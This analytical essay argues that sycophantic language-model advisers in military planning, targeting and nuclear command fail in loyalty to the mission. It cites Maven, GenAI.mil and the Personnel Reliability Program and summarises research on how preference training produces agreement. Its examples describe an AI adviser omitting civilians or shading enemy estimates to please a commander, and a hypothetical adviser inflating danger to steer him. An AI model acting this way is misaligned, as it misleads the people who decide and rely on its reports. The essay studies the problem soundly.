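# Sycophantic and Deferential Advice as a Trustworthiness Failure of Military Decision Aids

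## Language-model advisers in military decision-making

An artificial-intelligence system is sycophantic when it shifts its output toward what the user seems to favour and the evidence does not warrant the shift. Suppose an officer planning a strike tells her software that the target area should be clear of civilians by now and asks it to confirm this. The software has four reports on the area, including one from that morning that describes families moving back into two houses there, but it confirms that the area is clear. If she had asked only who was in the area, the software would have used the same reports and listed the families.

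Armed forces are quickly bringing language models into planning and intelligence work, where the person asking the question usually has rank, a plan and a deadline. If a model can produce the right answer but gives the one that person wants to hear, better accuracy alone may not fix the problem. Unlike ordinary error, this begins to look like a failure of loyalty to the mission rather than of competence.

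### Classifiers and advisers

A decision aid is software that sorts information, makes estimates or gives recommendations for a military decision-maker, who still makes the decision. One platform can hold several kinds of aid. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes such a platform, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting. One of its aids is a ranking algorithm. The operator selects a target, the algorithm proposes aircraft or other assets for the strike, and the operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

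Maven also contains classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Its computer-vision models search satellite and drone video for objects of military interest and mark each one on the analyst's screen with a yellow box and a label, which the analyst then reviews. The task is narrow and has a right answer, since an object either is a missile launcher or is not. The analyst's hopes cannot affect the label, because the model's input is the image.

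A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can answer or continue almost any passage in ordinary language. An adviser is a decision aid that runs on a language model, so an officer can question it and argue with it. Its tasks are less clearly defined than the classifier's. It may condense forty reports to a page, estimate what an enemy commander intends, or recommend one course of action over another, and often nobody can tell at the time whether the answer is right. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action, and look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. An adviser that works from those detections may repeat a classifier's mistake, such as reporting a truck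 as a launcher.

An adviser can also take in the commander's lean, which is the answer or course of action that he has stated or implied he favours. This can come from the wording of a question, earlier messages in the same conversation, or a planning document that a staff officer uploads with the commander's preferences in it.

An adviser is sycophantic when its output changes to suit the user even though the evidence has not changed. One can test for this by giving the same adviser the same reports while varying which answer the user seems to want. Agreement alone is not sycophancy. If all four reports in the officer's case showed an empty area, "yes, it is clear" would be the correct reply. The adviser should also revise its estimate if she adds a relevant fact, such as that a patrol searched the two houses an hour ago and found nobody. A sycophantic answer need not contain a false statement.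 The adviser might leave the families to the last line, or turn "families are returning" into "some civilian movement is possible". Part of the cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people rate more highly.

### Office work on GenAI.mil

The US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since a 2025 executive order) offers language models to its general workforce through a portal, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. By then more than 1.7 million of its roughly three million personnel had used the portal, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The models are accredited for sensitive but unclassified material, and the department's release on ChatGPT Mil lists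 the intended work as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Anthropic's Claude was also due to join the portal but did not. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that the company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes.

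Officials describe this as office work. Pentagon and OpenAI officials, speaking on background for Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. But planning is harder to separate from combat. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in Southern Command's area. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, according to the department's statement to Congress, which Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) repeated. A much larger staff would ordinarily take six to nine months. An exercise order doesn't put lives at risk in combat, but writing one still requires choosing assumptions about the enemy and preferring one course of action to another, and a commander's preferences can influence both choices.

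Personnel are also increasingly expected to use AI. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) quotes a message in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the workforce that AI "should be your teammate". In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous official says that members of the official's team may not bring in a product that they have not run through AI at least once. A superior in such an office receives work that has been through AI even if he never uses the portal himself.

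### Operational advice through Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System runs on classified networks and puts satellite images, drone video, signals intelligence and other feeds on a single map. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Users access language models through a Palantir software layer that provides interactive assistants and document analysis. Claude was the first model from a leading AI company on the classified networks. According to CSIS, it was also the model that supplied Maven's language functions.

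Maven's largest test so far was Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 and lasted 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said during the campaign that AI tools helped his forces sift data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he named no system. Cameron Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported that users went through 20 billion tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes) a day. That is heavy use, but the figure does not separate targeting from routine summaries.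 In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago", which in effect confirmed that Claude had been in the system.

Accounts of Claude's role in the Iran war rely on unnamed sources, who disagree. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on two people familiar with the process, that Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. A source who spoke to CBS News described a smaller role, mainly sifting and summarising intelligence reports, with humans still in control of targeting. According to *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (Defense One, 2026), Claude appears to be an add-on to Maven, whose data fusion and damage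 assessment predate language models. In that analysis, Claude helps the other modules work together but does not itself recommend targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states the targeting role as fact but cites the Post for it, so it adds no independent evidence.

In a sworn statement in June, Stanley said that Maven workflows had let US forces send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and he credited a version of xAI's Grok, Gungor (2026) reports in *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war*. He made the statement in a case over gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. He was arguing against their closure, so the department had a reason to stress Grok's role. It remains unclear which model did what in the campaign.

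Sycophancy could occur even in the smaller role of summarizing reports, because a summary puts some reports first and leaves others out. The officer in the opening example went wrong by relying on a one-line summary of four reports.

The models behind Maven also keep changing. Michael said that its users had liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. Users may like a model because it agrees with them, so their preference is weak evidence that its advice is good. Kane and Chaudhry report that eight AI vendors have been authorised for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks since May, up from one, and that the department must adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. They see no matching growth in its capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A test of one adviser's deference may therefore describe a model that its users no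 longer use.

### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support decisions and carry orders. In the United States, satellites and radars watch for missile launches, and command centres assess their data. Senior officers brief the president in an emergency conference, and dedicated links carry any order to bombers, submarines and missile crews. The people in these posts work under stress, and the Defense Department vets them through its Personnel Reliability Program.

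None of the deployments above puts a language model in that chain, but officials and analysts have proposed using AI in its supporting parts. In warning, software could help tell a real launch from a false signal, which is mostly a classification task. It could also merge and condense data from many sensors and agencies in the few minutes a watch officer has, or help planners compare options as forces and targets change. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in October 2024 that AI should speed up the flow of information to decision-makers but must never make their decisions for them.

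In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. A language-model adviser could still affect the outcome without breaching either statement. Suppose a model summarized the intelligence and an officer read the summary aloud on a call. Humans would still have done the informing and the deciding, but the officer would have passed on any slant in the summary toward what the senior people on the call already believed. This risk applies to models that write summaries and plans, and hardly arises for a classifier that labels a radar track.

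### Warnings from China and India

Two military publications warned about the problem in the second quarter of 2026 without reporting findings. On 9 June, PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, ran an article on the "dangers of AI sycophancy", a subject on which the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik has also written a paper. According to Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the newspaper described models that cater to their users' preferences so much that they endorse blatant errors over objective facts. It attributed the tendency to training mechanisms and human feedback. It expected the damage to occur in command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming, where a model could distort assessments to validate a choice the user had already made. Liu does not mention any model tests or incidents.

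Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian Navy commander, makes a longer argument in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, published in the Journal of the United Service Institution of India. He describes a loop in which planners build doctrine and past data into a system, the system gives low confidence scores to events that fit neither, and those events end up in annexes. A commander in a hurry then accepts whatever matches his assumptions. Srivatsan argues that sycophancy strengthens this loop because the system gives target lists to a commander who prefers strikes to diplomacy and never presents the alternatives.

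Srivatsan argues that the Iran war validates this account, but his evidence does not establish that. He reports no test and quotes no output from any tool, and he constructed the table of how a commander's preferences bend an AI's response himself. One of his four cases is the strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 175 people. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation, as Defense One describes it, points to an outdated record. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. That error could have happened whatever anyone wanted to hear. In another case, he argues that AI tools gave a low probability to Iran's closing the Strait of Hormuz because Iran had not behaved that way before. A system that relies on past behaviour would make the same mistake whether the commander feared a closure or dismissed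 it. To show sycophancy, Srivatsan would have to show that the tools' estimates changed with the commander's views.

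## Why agreeing with the commander can be a failure of loyalty

Armed forces already vet people for duties in which a careless or dishonest person could do great harm. For nuclear duties, the United States uses the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which examines more than skill. A missile officer who knows every procedure can still lose his post for misleading his superiors. The case for calling sycophancy a failure of loyalty rests on the same distinction between what an adviser can do and what others can depend on it to do.

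### What the Personnel Reliability Program certifies

The programme's rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in May 2022. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries up to July 2026, still shows that version as the latest.

The manual divides nuclear posts into two classes. People in critical positions, such as pilots and missile crews, can directly or indirectly cause the use of a weapon, control the codes and messages that authorise its use, or have both access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it undetected. People in controlled positions either guard the weapons or, like crane operators who handle them, have access without that technical knowledge. Clerks and cooks in the same unit have no access and need no certification.

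The manual's requirements for either class are mostly about character. A person must be dependable, alert, technically proficient and able to adjust to changing conditions and emergencies. They must also have emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear duty. Wellerstein (2018), in *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, reproduces the same criteria from the instruction that the manual implements.

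The decision is made by a certifying official, who is responsible for nuclear operations and has enough personal contact with his subordinates to evaluate them continually. He reviews the candidate's security investigation and personnel file, takes medical advice on the health records, and interviews the candidate in person. He then makes what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person, rather than adding up a score. A higher-level reviewing official manages the programme and normally screens and certifies the certifying official too.

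Certification lasts only as long as the person keeps meeting the standards. In what the manual calls continuing evaluation, the certifying official considers work and behaviour, on and off duty, using his own observations and reports from colleagues. Everyone in the programme must report anything about himself or another member that might affect reliability. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), which supplements the manual, a person who fails to report may cast doubt on his own reliability. If a deployment or leave prevents anyone from evaluating a member for more than 60 days, the Air Force requires the certifying official to have the member's records for that period screened and to conduct an interview before the member returns to nuclear duty.

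When a doubt arises, the certifying official can suspend the person from nuclear duties without starting a permanent removal. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. If the official concludes that the person no longer meets the standards, he begins decertification. He must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a reviewing official then examines the case. If the reviewing official agrees, the removal goes on the person's permanent record. The person can return only if the cause is gone, the head of the service or agency approves, and they pass the initial screening again. The Air Force supplement adds that removal is not a punishment and need not count against someone for other work. An official can therefore act on a loss of confidence without proving misconduct.

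Several grounds for doubt concern honesty. Under "personal conduct" the manual lists lack of candour, dishonesty and deliberately providing false or misleading information. Correcting a falsehood promptly, before being confronted with the facts, counts in a person's favour. A staff officer who altered an estimate to please his general could fall under these headings.

But the PRP does not test for sycophancy. The manual does not list eagerness to please a superior as a concern, and its format for annual statistics puts all removals for personal conduct in one category, so readers cannot tell from the totals how many involved a lack of candour. Another weakness is that the certifying official may be the superior who receives the unwelcome report, and his loss of confidence in a subordinate is enough to require decertification. The reviewing official offers some protection against a superior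 who mistakes disagreement for unreliability.

In the manual, "reliability" covers all of this, from technical skill to integrity and allegiance, and both "untrustworthiness" and "unreliability" are listed as reasons why someone might be unsuitable. For a decision aid, it helps to define reliability more narrowly, as performing a specified task correctly and consistently under stated conditions. Trustworthiness then means reliability together with a disposition to serve the purpose for which one is relied on, even when that is unwelcome. This is closer to the distinction that philosophers and organisational researchers make.

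### Relying on someone and trusting them

In *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 article in the journal Ethics, Annette Baier distinguished trusting other people from merely relying on them. Trust depends on their good will toward us, she argued, while reliance can rest on their habits, fears or self-interest. People who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down". Immanuel Kant's neighbours merely relied on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

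Baier also described trust as leaving something we value in another person's care, with some discretion over how to look after it. We let a surgeon or a plumber decide what needs doing because we could not decide it ourselves. This discretion also exposes us to harm that we have not yet noticed, because they can hide bad work by presenting a harmful choice as an honest judgment that turned out badly.

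An adviser that summarises reports has this kind of discretion, because the reader cannot see what was left out unless she reads all the reports. A classifier has much less, since an analyst can check its label against the image. Baier points out that wider discretion makes it harder to tell when someone has failed our trust, and this applies to the open-ended tasks for which armed forces want language models.

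*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) draws on earlier studies to identify three qualities that lead one person to trust another at work. Ability is skill in a particular field, so an excellent analyst may still be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that this person finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a lack of any one can undermine trust.

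Consistency is not enough for trust on this account. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff can predict his reaction, so they do not risk telling him. An adviser that always agrees with its user would be just as predictable, and its agreement would carry no information.

Their discussion of benevolence shows how serving a person can differ from serving an organisation. A manager who is attached to an employee may protect her from the consequences of a mistake, while one who isn't may use what he knows about it in whatever way helps the company most, even at her expense. They also describe a capable manager of doubtful integrity who gives a favourite employee resources that others need. She has reason to trust him, but she may wonder when he will betray her too.

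A sycophantic adviser may be highly capable and may seem to the commander to be on his side. It fails on integrity because it violates a principle he would endorse on reflection, that an estimate should follow the evidence. The word "loyalty" can hide this failure because it can refer to the commander or to the mission. Mayer and colleagues place loyalty under benevolence, as an attachment to the person who trusts, but loyalty to the mission is closer to what they call integrity.

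Their model also concerns perceived qualities, so it predicts when people will trust rather than whether that trust is warranted. They propose, but do not test in the article, that perceived benevolence matters more as a relationship goes on. If they are right and agreement looks like benevolence, an agreeable adviser could gain influence over months of use without its advice getting any better.

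### From a changed answer to a failure of loyalty

In the example of the officer with four reports on a target area, the software lists the returning families when she simply asks who is there, so it can find that fact and identify it as important. It leaves them out when she asks it to confirm that the area is clear, even though her request adds no new information about the area.

The software read the reports well enough when the question was neutral, so poor reading does not explain the difference. Only the answer the commander would welcome had changed. The second answer served her hope for confirmation instead of her interest, and her force's, in learning what they needed to know.

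The argument depends on each of these facts, any of which might be missing in a real case. If the software also overlooks the families when the question is worded neutrally, it lacks the ability to spot them, and the fault is ordinary error. If its answers vary between attempts however she phrases the question, a single pair of answers proves nothing, and someone has to repeat the comparison many times. If her remark had contained new evidence, some change in the answer would be reasonable. Evidence that models can hold the better answer internally while giving a worse one would strengthen the first step, but the comparison of outputs does not depend on it.

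An adviser who gives the commander what he asked for can still be disloyal, because pleasing the commander is not the same as serving his mission. The commander's superiors gave him aircraft and authority so that he could strike a military target lawfully, and he will have to answer for the result. Hearing that the area is clear pleases him for a moment but does not help him do either. The PRP's criteria support this view, since they require allegiance to the United States and mention no allegiance to a particular commander.

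Agreeing with the commander and being loyal to him usually coincide. A competent commander is often right, so an adviser that always agrees with him is often right too, and its habit of agreeing can go unnoticed for a long time. The habit does damage when the commander is wrong and most needs an adviser.

In Wavell Room's *Bullshit & Botshit*, Manish Tayal, a Royal Navy medical officer and ethicist, uses the Iraq Inquiry as his human example. The inquiry examined Britain's part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and its aftermath. Its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, said when he presented its report in July 2016 that policy had rested on flawed intelligence and assessments. In the passages Tayal quotes, Chilcot also described judgements "presented with a certainty that was not justified" and added that "they were not challenged, and they should have been."

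Tayal sees this as a cultural failure, in which senior leaders' conviction skewed information toward the account they favoured. He describes how that can happen without anyone lying. A junior staff member leaves an awkward fact out of a briefing for fear of looking negative. A staff officer senses which course of action the commander prefers and, perhaps without noticing, stresses the evidence for it.

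Chilcot's quoted words support only part of this. They establish that the assessments were flawed, too certain and unchallenged, but not that anyone had a better estimate and softened it to please a minister. If the analysts believed what they wrote, they erred through lack of competence or an assumption that everyone shared, and the lack of challenge was a second failure. The case is better evidence of why challenge matters than of how often people shade their advice. Leaders who are convinced of a threat may welcome firm intelligence, but before a war they have a greater need to know where it is weak.

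### Legitimate deference

An adviser should defer to a commander on the aim of an operation, which objectives come first and how much risk to accept, because he has the authority to decide these things. It should also help carry out his lawful decisions, including ones it recommended against. But it should not defer to him on matters of fact. When he is deciding whether to attack a garrison, for example, his rank has no bearing on how many soldiers are in it.

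Suppose a commander wants his brigade across a river by dawn. Drone images, intercepted radio traffic and a prisoner's account suggest that about 400 soldiers hold the far bank. The adviser therefore estimates a one-in-three chance that a dawn crossing will fail. The commander has said he will accept no more than a one-in-four chance of failure, so the adviser recommends waiting for more artillery.

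In one version of the conversation, he replies that a neighbouring unit will be cut off if he waits, and that he will now accept an even chance of failure. The adviser switches to recommending the dawn crossing. It still reports 400 defenders and a one-in-three chance of failure.

In the other version, he leaves his limit at one in four and says, without citing any report, that there can't be more than 150 men over there. The adviser lowers its estimate to 150, puts the chance of failure at one in ten and recommends the dawn crossing.

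Both conversations end with the same recommendation and a satisfied commander. In the first, he knowingly accepts a one-in-three risk for a reason he is entitled to weigh. In the second, he had said he would refuse a one-in-three risk, but he takes it believing that it is one in ten.

The general rule follows from how a recommendation combines estimates of how likely each outcome is with judgments of how much each outcome matters. In decision theory, the worth of a course of action *a* is usually written as the sum, over every possible outcome *o*, of *p*(*o* | *a*, *E*) × *v*(*o*), where *p* is the probability of the outcome given that action and the evidence *E*, and *v* is the value of the outcome. The commander sets *v* and can add a limit on risk, as he does at the river, but his wishes should not affect *p*. If he knows something that the adviser does not, that knowledge belongs in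 *E*, and *p* should then change. It takes careful testing to distinguish such reasonable updating from sycophancy.

A recommendation can thus change after the commander states a preference without being sycophantic. Judging the change requires checking whether the estimates changed too, which is difficult when the language is vague. If the adviser writes only that the risk is "manageable", the commander cannot tell whether it has lowered its estimate of the danger or taken account of his willingness to accept more. Reporting the one-in-three estimate separately from the limit on the risk he will accept would make this clear.

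The same boundary rules out exaggerating danger to make the commander more cautious. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody left the decoration to him. An adviser that falsely reported 600 defenders to steer the commander away from a risky crossing would overstep in the same way, because it would be taking over his decision about risk.

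### Whether software can be disloyal

Tayal argues that a language model calculates which word is likely to come next and has nothing like the staff officer's motives. It has no concept of truth, no fear of a commander and no career to protect. On his account, it gives a confirming answer to a leading question because that is the most likely continuation. He concludes that people and machines need different remedies. An armed force can make it safer for juniors to speak up, but it cannot give a model moral courage, so its people must check what the model produces.

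He may well be right about motives, but his own evidence concerns fabrication, which is a different fault. When he asked a leading model for academic literature on automation and bias, every reference it gave him was spurious. His request, as he describes it, included no preferred answer, so the episode cannot show the model shifting toward one. His explanation of agreement also leaves out preference training. He disputes the idea of a motive behind the pattern of behaviour, but he accepts the pattern itself. He calls the machine "by its very nature, deferential" and warns that officers may unconsciously shift onto it the deference they expect from juniors.

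One could accept that models defer to commanders and still call this incompetence rather than disloyalty. A good analyst knows how much weight to give a commander's hunch, and perhaps the model gives it too much. People who state something as fact in ordinary conversation are often right, so a model that moves toward the speaker's view may be applying a sensible habit in the wrong setting. On this view, the model needs better judgment about social cues, and describing the problem as disloyalty adds nothing useful.

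If the commander at the river says he believes there are 150 defenders and the adviser lowers its estimate, it may be treating his belief as stronger evidence than it is. If he says only that he hopes the garrison is weak, he has given the adviser no evidence to overvalue, so a lower estimate is harder to explain as a mistake about evidence.

Calling every such case a failure of "competence" also obscures a useful distinction. A staff officer who reads the map correctly but reports what his general wants would count as incompetent in the same sense as one who cannot read a map. Yet an exam with neutral questions would catch only the second officer, and lessons in map reading would help only him. Keeping the distinction for decision aids likewise helps an armed force decide what to test and what to fix. The competence view would be more plausible if models stopped bending their estimates as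 their general ability improved, without any training aimed at the problem.

A further objection attributes the disloyalty to the developer. People chose the training that produced the agreeable answers, and a company that sells a product on user satisfaction has a commercial reason to keep them. Baier's account supports this objection because it allows us to trust artificial persons such as firms. The armed force trusted the company with the quality of the aid's advice, so the company can let the force down in the full sense.

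This is right about responsibility, though the officials who buy and approve an adviser share it. But the armed force still needs to describe the adviser itself. If a shopkeeper rigs his scales, the dishonesty is his, but an inspector still has to test the scales to find the fault. The armed force also cannot infer the adviser's behaviour from the company's intentions. A developer might want candid advice and still produce a model that flatters, because the people who rated its answers preferred agreement.

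These objections are much weaker if loyalty to the mission is a property of behaviour. An adviser has it when its reports follow the evidence and the mission's aims rather than the user's approval. Glass is brittle because it would shatter if struck, which requires no motive. Similarly, an adviser is disloyal if its estimate of enemy strength would fall whenever the commander hoped for a lower one.

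Judging by behaviour has some precedent. Mayer and colleagues apply their definition of trust to any identifiable party who is "perceived to act and react with volition", which does not require proof that the party has a will. This may explain why officers would treat an adviser as a colleague, but it doesn't show that they should, since a perception can be mistaken. The PRP is a better precedent because its certifying officials cannot inspect anyone's motives either, so they judge by conduct, records and colleagues' reports.

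Still, the behavioural definition leaves no room for blaming the adviser or accusing it of betrayal. On Baier's account, someone who depends on a thing that has no good will is only relying on it. The officer with the four reports could then be disappointed in her software, but only the people who built, bought or approved it could have let her down.

The definition also describes only a pattern of behaviour, not its cause. Calling an officer disloyal suggests a reason for his conduct, such as ambition or fear, that a superior can act on. The adviser's behaviour results from how developers trained it, so remedies that appeal to conscience or pride will not work.

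A language model's record of candor also gives weaker grounds for prediction than an officer's. When an officer has given unwelcome news to three commanders, people reasonably expect him to do the same with a fourth, because they take his record as a sign of character and have long experience of how character carries over from one setting to another. They have much less experience of this with language models. A model that answered one set of questions candidly might still defer when a commander words his hopes differently or when the developer replaces the model with a newer version.

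## How a model comes to agree with its user

After a language model's initial training on text, developers usually turn it into an assistant in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference training comes next, and it can reward agreement because people may rate an answer partly by whether it matches their views.

### From ratings to a habit

Preference training usually starts with the model generating two answers to a question. A rater picks the better one. Raters can't judge every answer the model will produce in training, so developers use a large set of these choices to train a second model, called the reward model. It takes a question and an answer and produces a number, the reward, that predicts how much raters would like the answer.

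The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same question, the probability that a rater prefers A is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

The probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, and 95% when A's is higher by 3. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

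The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some strange text might score well, so developers also penalise the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best model under this penalty gives each answer with a probability proportional to its earlier probability times exp(*r*/β). A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same formula but adjusts the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

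Suppose a planner writes that he expects the enemy to withdraw and asks for an assessment. One answer agrees with him, and another, equally well written, states that the evidence is too thin to tell. Raters can't check which is right, and 55 out of 100 pick the answer that agrees. To fit that result, the reward model must score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Suppose also that the language model gave the two answers equally often before preference training. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 55% of the time, the same rate at which the raters chose the agreeing answer. With β at 0.1, agreement becomes exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other answer, so the model agrees 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees 98% of the time. The raters' slight preference has produced a model that almost always agrees, although no rater wanted one that always does.

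Accuracy can outweigh the bonus for agreeing if raters recognise it. With a bonus of 0.2 and β at 0.1, a correct answer that earns 1 leads the agreeable answer by 0.8, and the model will almost never give the agreeable one. If raters can seldom tell which answer is correct, so that correctness earns only 0.1, the agreeable answer leads by 0.1 and the model gives it 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't reach the theoretical optimum. But if the same pattern holds in practice, the model should agree most readily on questions that raters find hard to check, such as what an enemy intends.

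### Evidence from real training

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues examined real ratings and found that an answer was more likely to win a comparison if it matched the user's views. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues summarise this result as a bias in the preference data that teaches models to agree with users instead of giving them accurate information.

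In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues recall that critics widely condemned the model for mirroring users' sentiments even when those sentiments were inaccurate or potentially harmful. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Such feedback is a form of preference data, and it comes from the same people whose views the answers might flatter.

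After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI added a reward signal to later training to target sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) cites the source for both events, the system card for GPT-5, which is the safety document that OpenAI published with that model in 2025. A developer can therefore use the same reward-based training to discourage agreement, provided that it can recognise unwarranted agreement when it scores an answer.

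Some developers publish a saved copy of their model after each stage of training, which allows a more direct test. Parikh tested four such series with questions about 20 personal decisions, such as which job offer to take. One version of each question was neutral: "Is the startup the better choice?" Another began by saying that the user had settled on the startup. In all four series, this statement raised agreement by more after the later stages of training than after the initial training on text. The largest increase came at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, where the effect of the statement grew from 19 percentage points to 42.

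The 19 points were there before DPO, so preference training can't be the only source of agreement. Wang and colleagues also tested seven models, some of which, such as Pythia 6.9B, had no preference training, and all seven often agreed with users' mistakes. In ordinary text, a reply often agrees with the last speaker, and a model that imitates text may pick this up. Tayal similarly argues that a confirming answer is simply the most likely continuation. His account explains some agreement, while the OLMo result suggests that preference training can greatly increase it.

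### What happens inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations to see whether it has the correct answer available when it agrees with a wrong one. Wang and colleagues tested seven open models, each with roughly seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. They asked each question once on its own and once after a user's statement of a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models gave the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

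These rates include some ordinary mistakes. A model that guessed at random among four options would match the user's wrong answer a quarter of the time, and the researchers counted questions whether or not the model could otherwise answer them. Still, agreement rose sharply when they added the user's opinion, which contained no argument or evidence.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer revises a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Normally the model turns only the last hidden state into an answer. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply that final step to earlier layers and see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Wang and colleagues then rescaled the scores *l* of the four options at each layer:

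score(*x*) = (*l*(*x*) − lowest *l*) / (highest *l* − lowest *l*)

The option that the layer favours most scores 1 and the least favoured scores 0. (The researchers also added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the first ten layers favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's. At about layers 16 to 19, the model moved toward the user's answer if the question included the user's opinion, and toward the correct answer otherwise. The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

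In the paper's results for Llama, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer when the user gave an opinion. This suggests that the model did not reach the right answer and then discard it, as the paper's title implies. It was more like an officer who hears his general's estimate of the enemy's strength and never does the calculation than one who works out the right figure and hides it. The comparison of answers in the loyalty argument would catch either officer, because both could have given the right figure if the general had kept quiet. But only the officer who hides the right figure has it in mind while he reports the wrong one.

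Wang and colleagues also tested causation by copying hidden states between the two versions of a question. When they put the state from the neutral version into the version with the opinion, Llama's agreement with the user fell by 36%. The opposite swap raised its rate of agreement to 47%, with wrong answers that nobody had suggested in that version. However, they made the swap at layer 32, Llama's last, where the hidden state already nearly determines the answer. The result confirms that the late layers carry the user's answer forward, but it is weaker evidence about how the opinion affects earlier layers.

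Another experiment supports the idea that a model can agree with a claim while its internal state marks the claim as false. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used simple arithmetic and factual questions, and kept only those that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. If a user claimed that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agreed, they counted this as sycophantic agreement, whereas agreeing with a user who correctly claimed 6 counted as genuine agreement. They treated exaggerated praise for the user, such as "You are brilliant", as a separate behaviour.

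For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's hidden states over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that did not. The difference is a direction in the space of possible hidden states. If two behaviours share a mechanism, their directions should be similar. The cosine of the angle between the directions measures this similarity. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

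In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had dropped to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat from layer 30. In the middle layers, the researchers could tell the two kinds of agreement apart almost perfectly from the hidden state alone, even though both consist of repeating the user's answer. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2.

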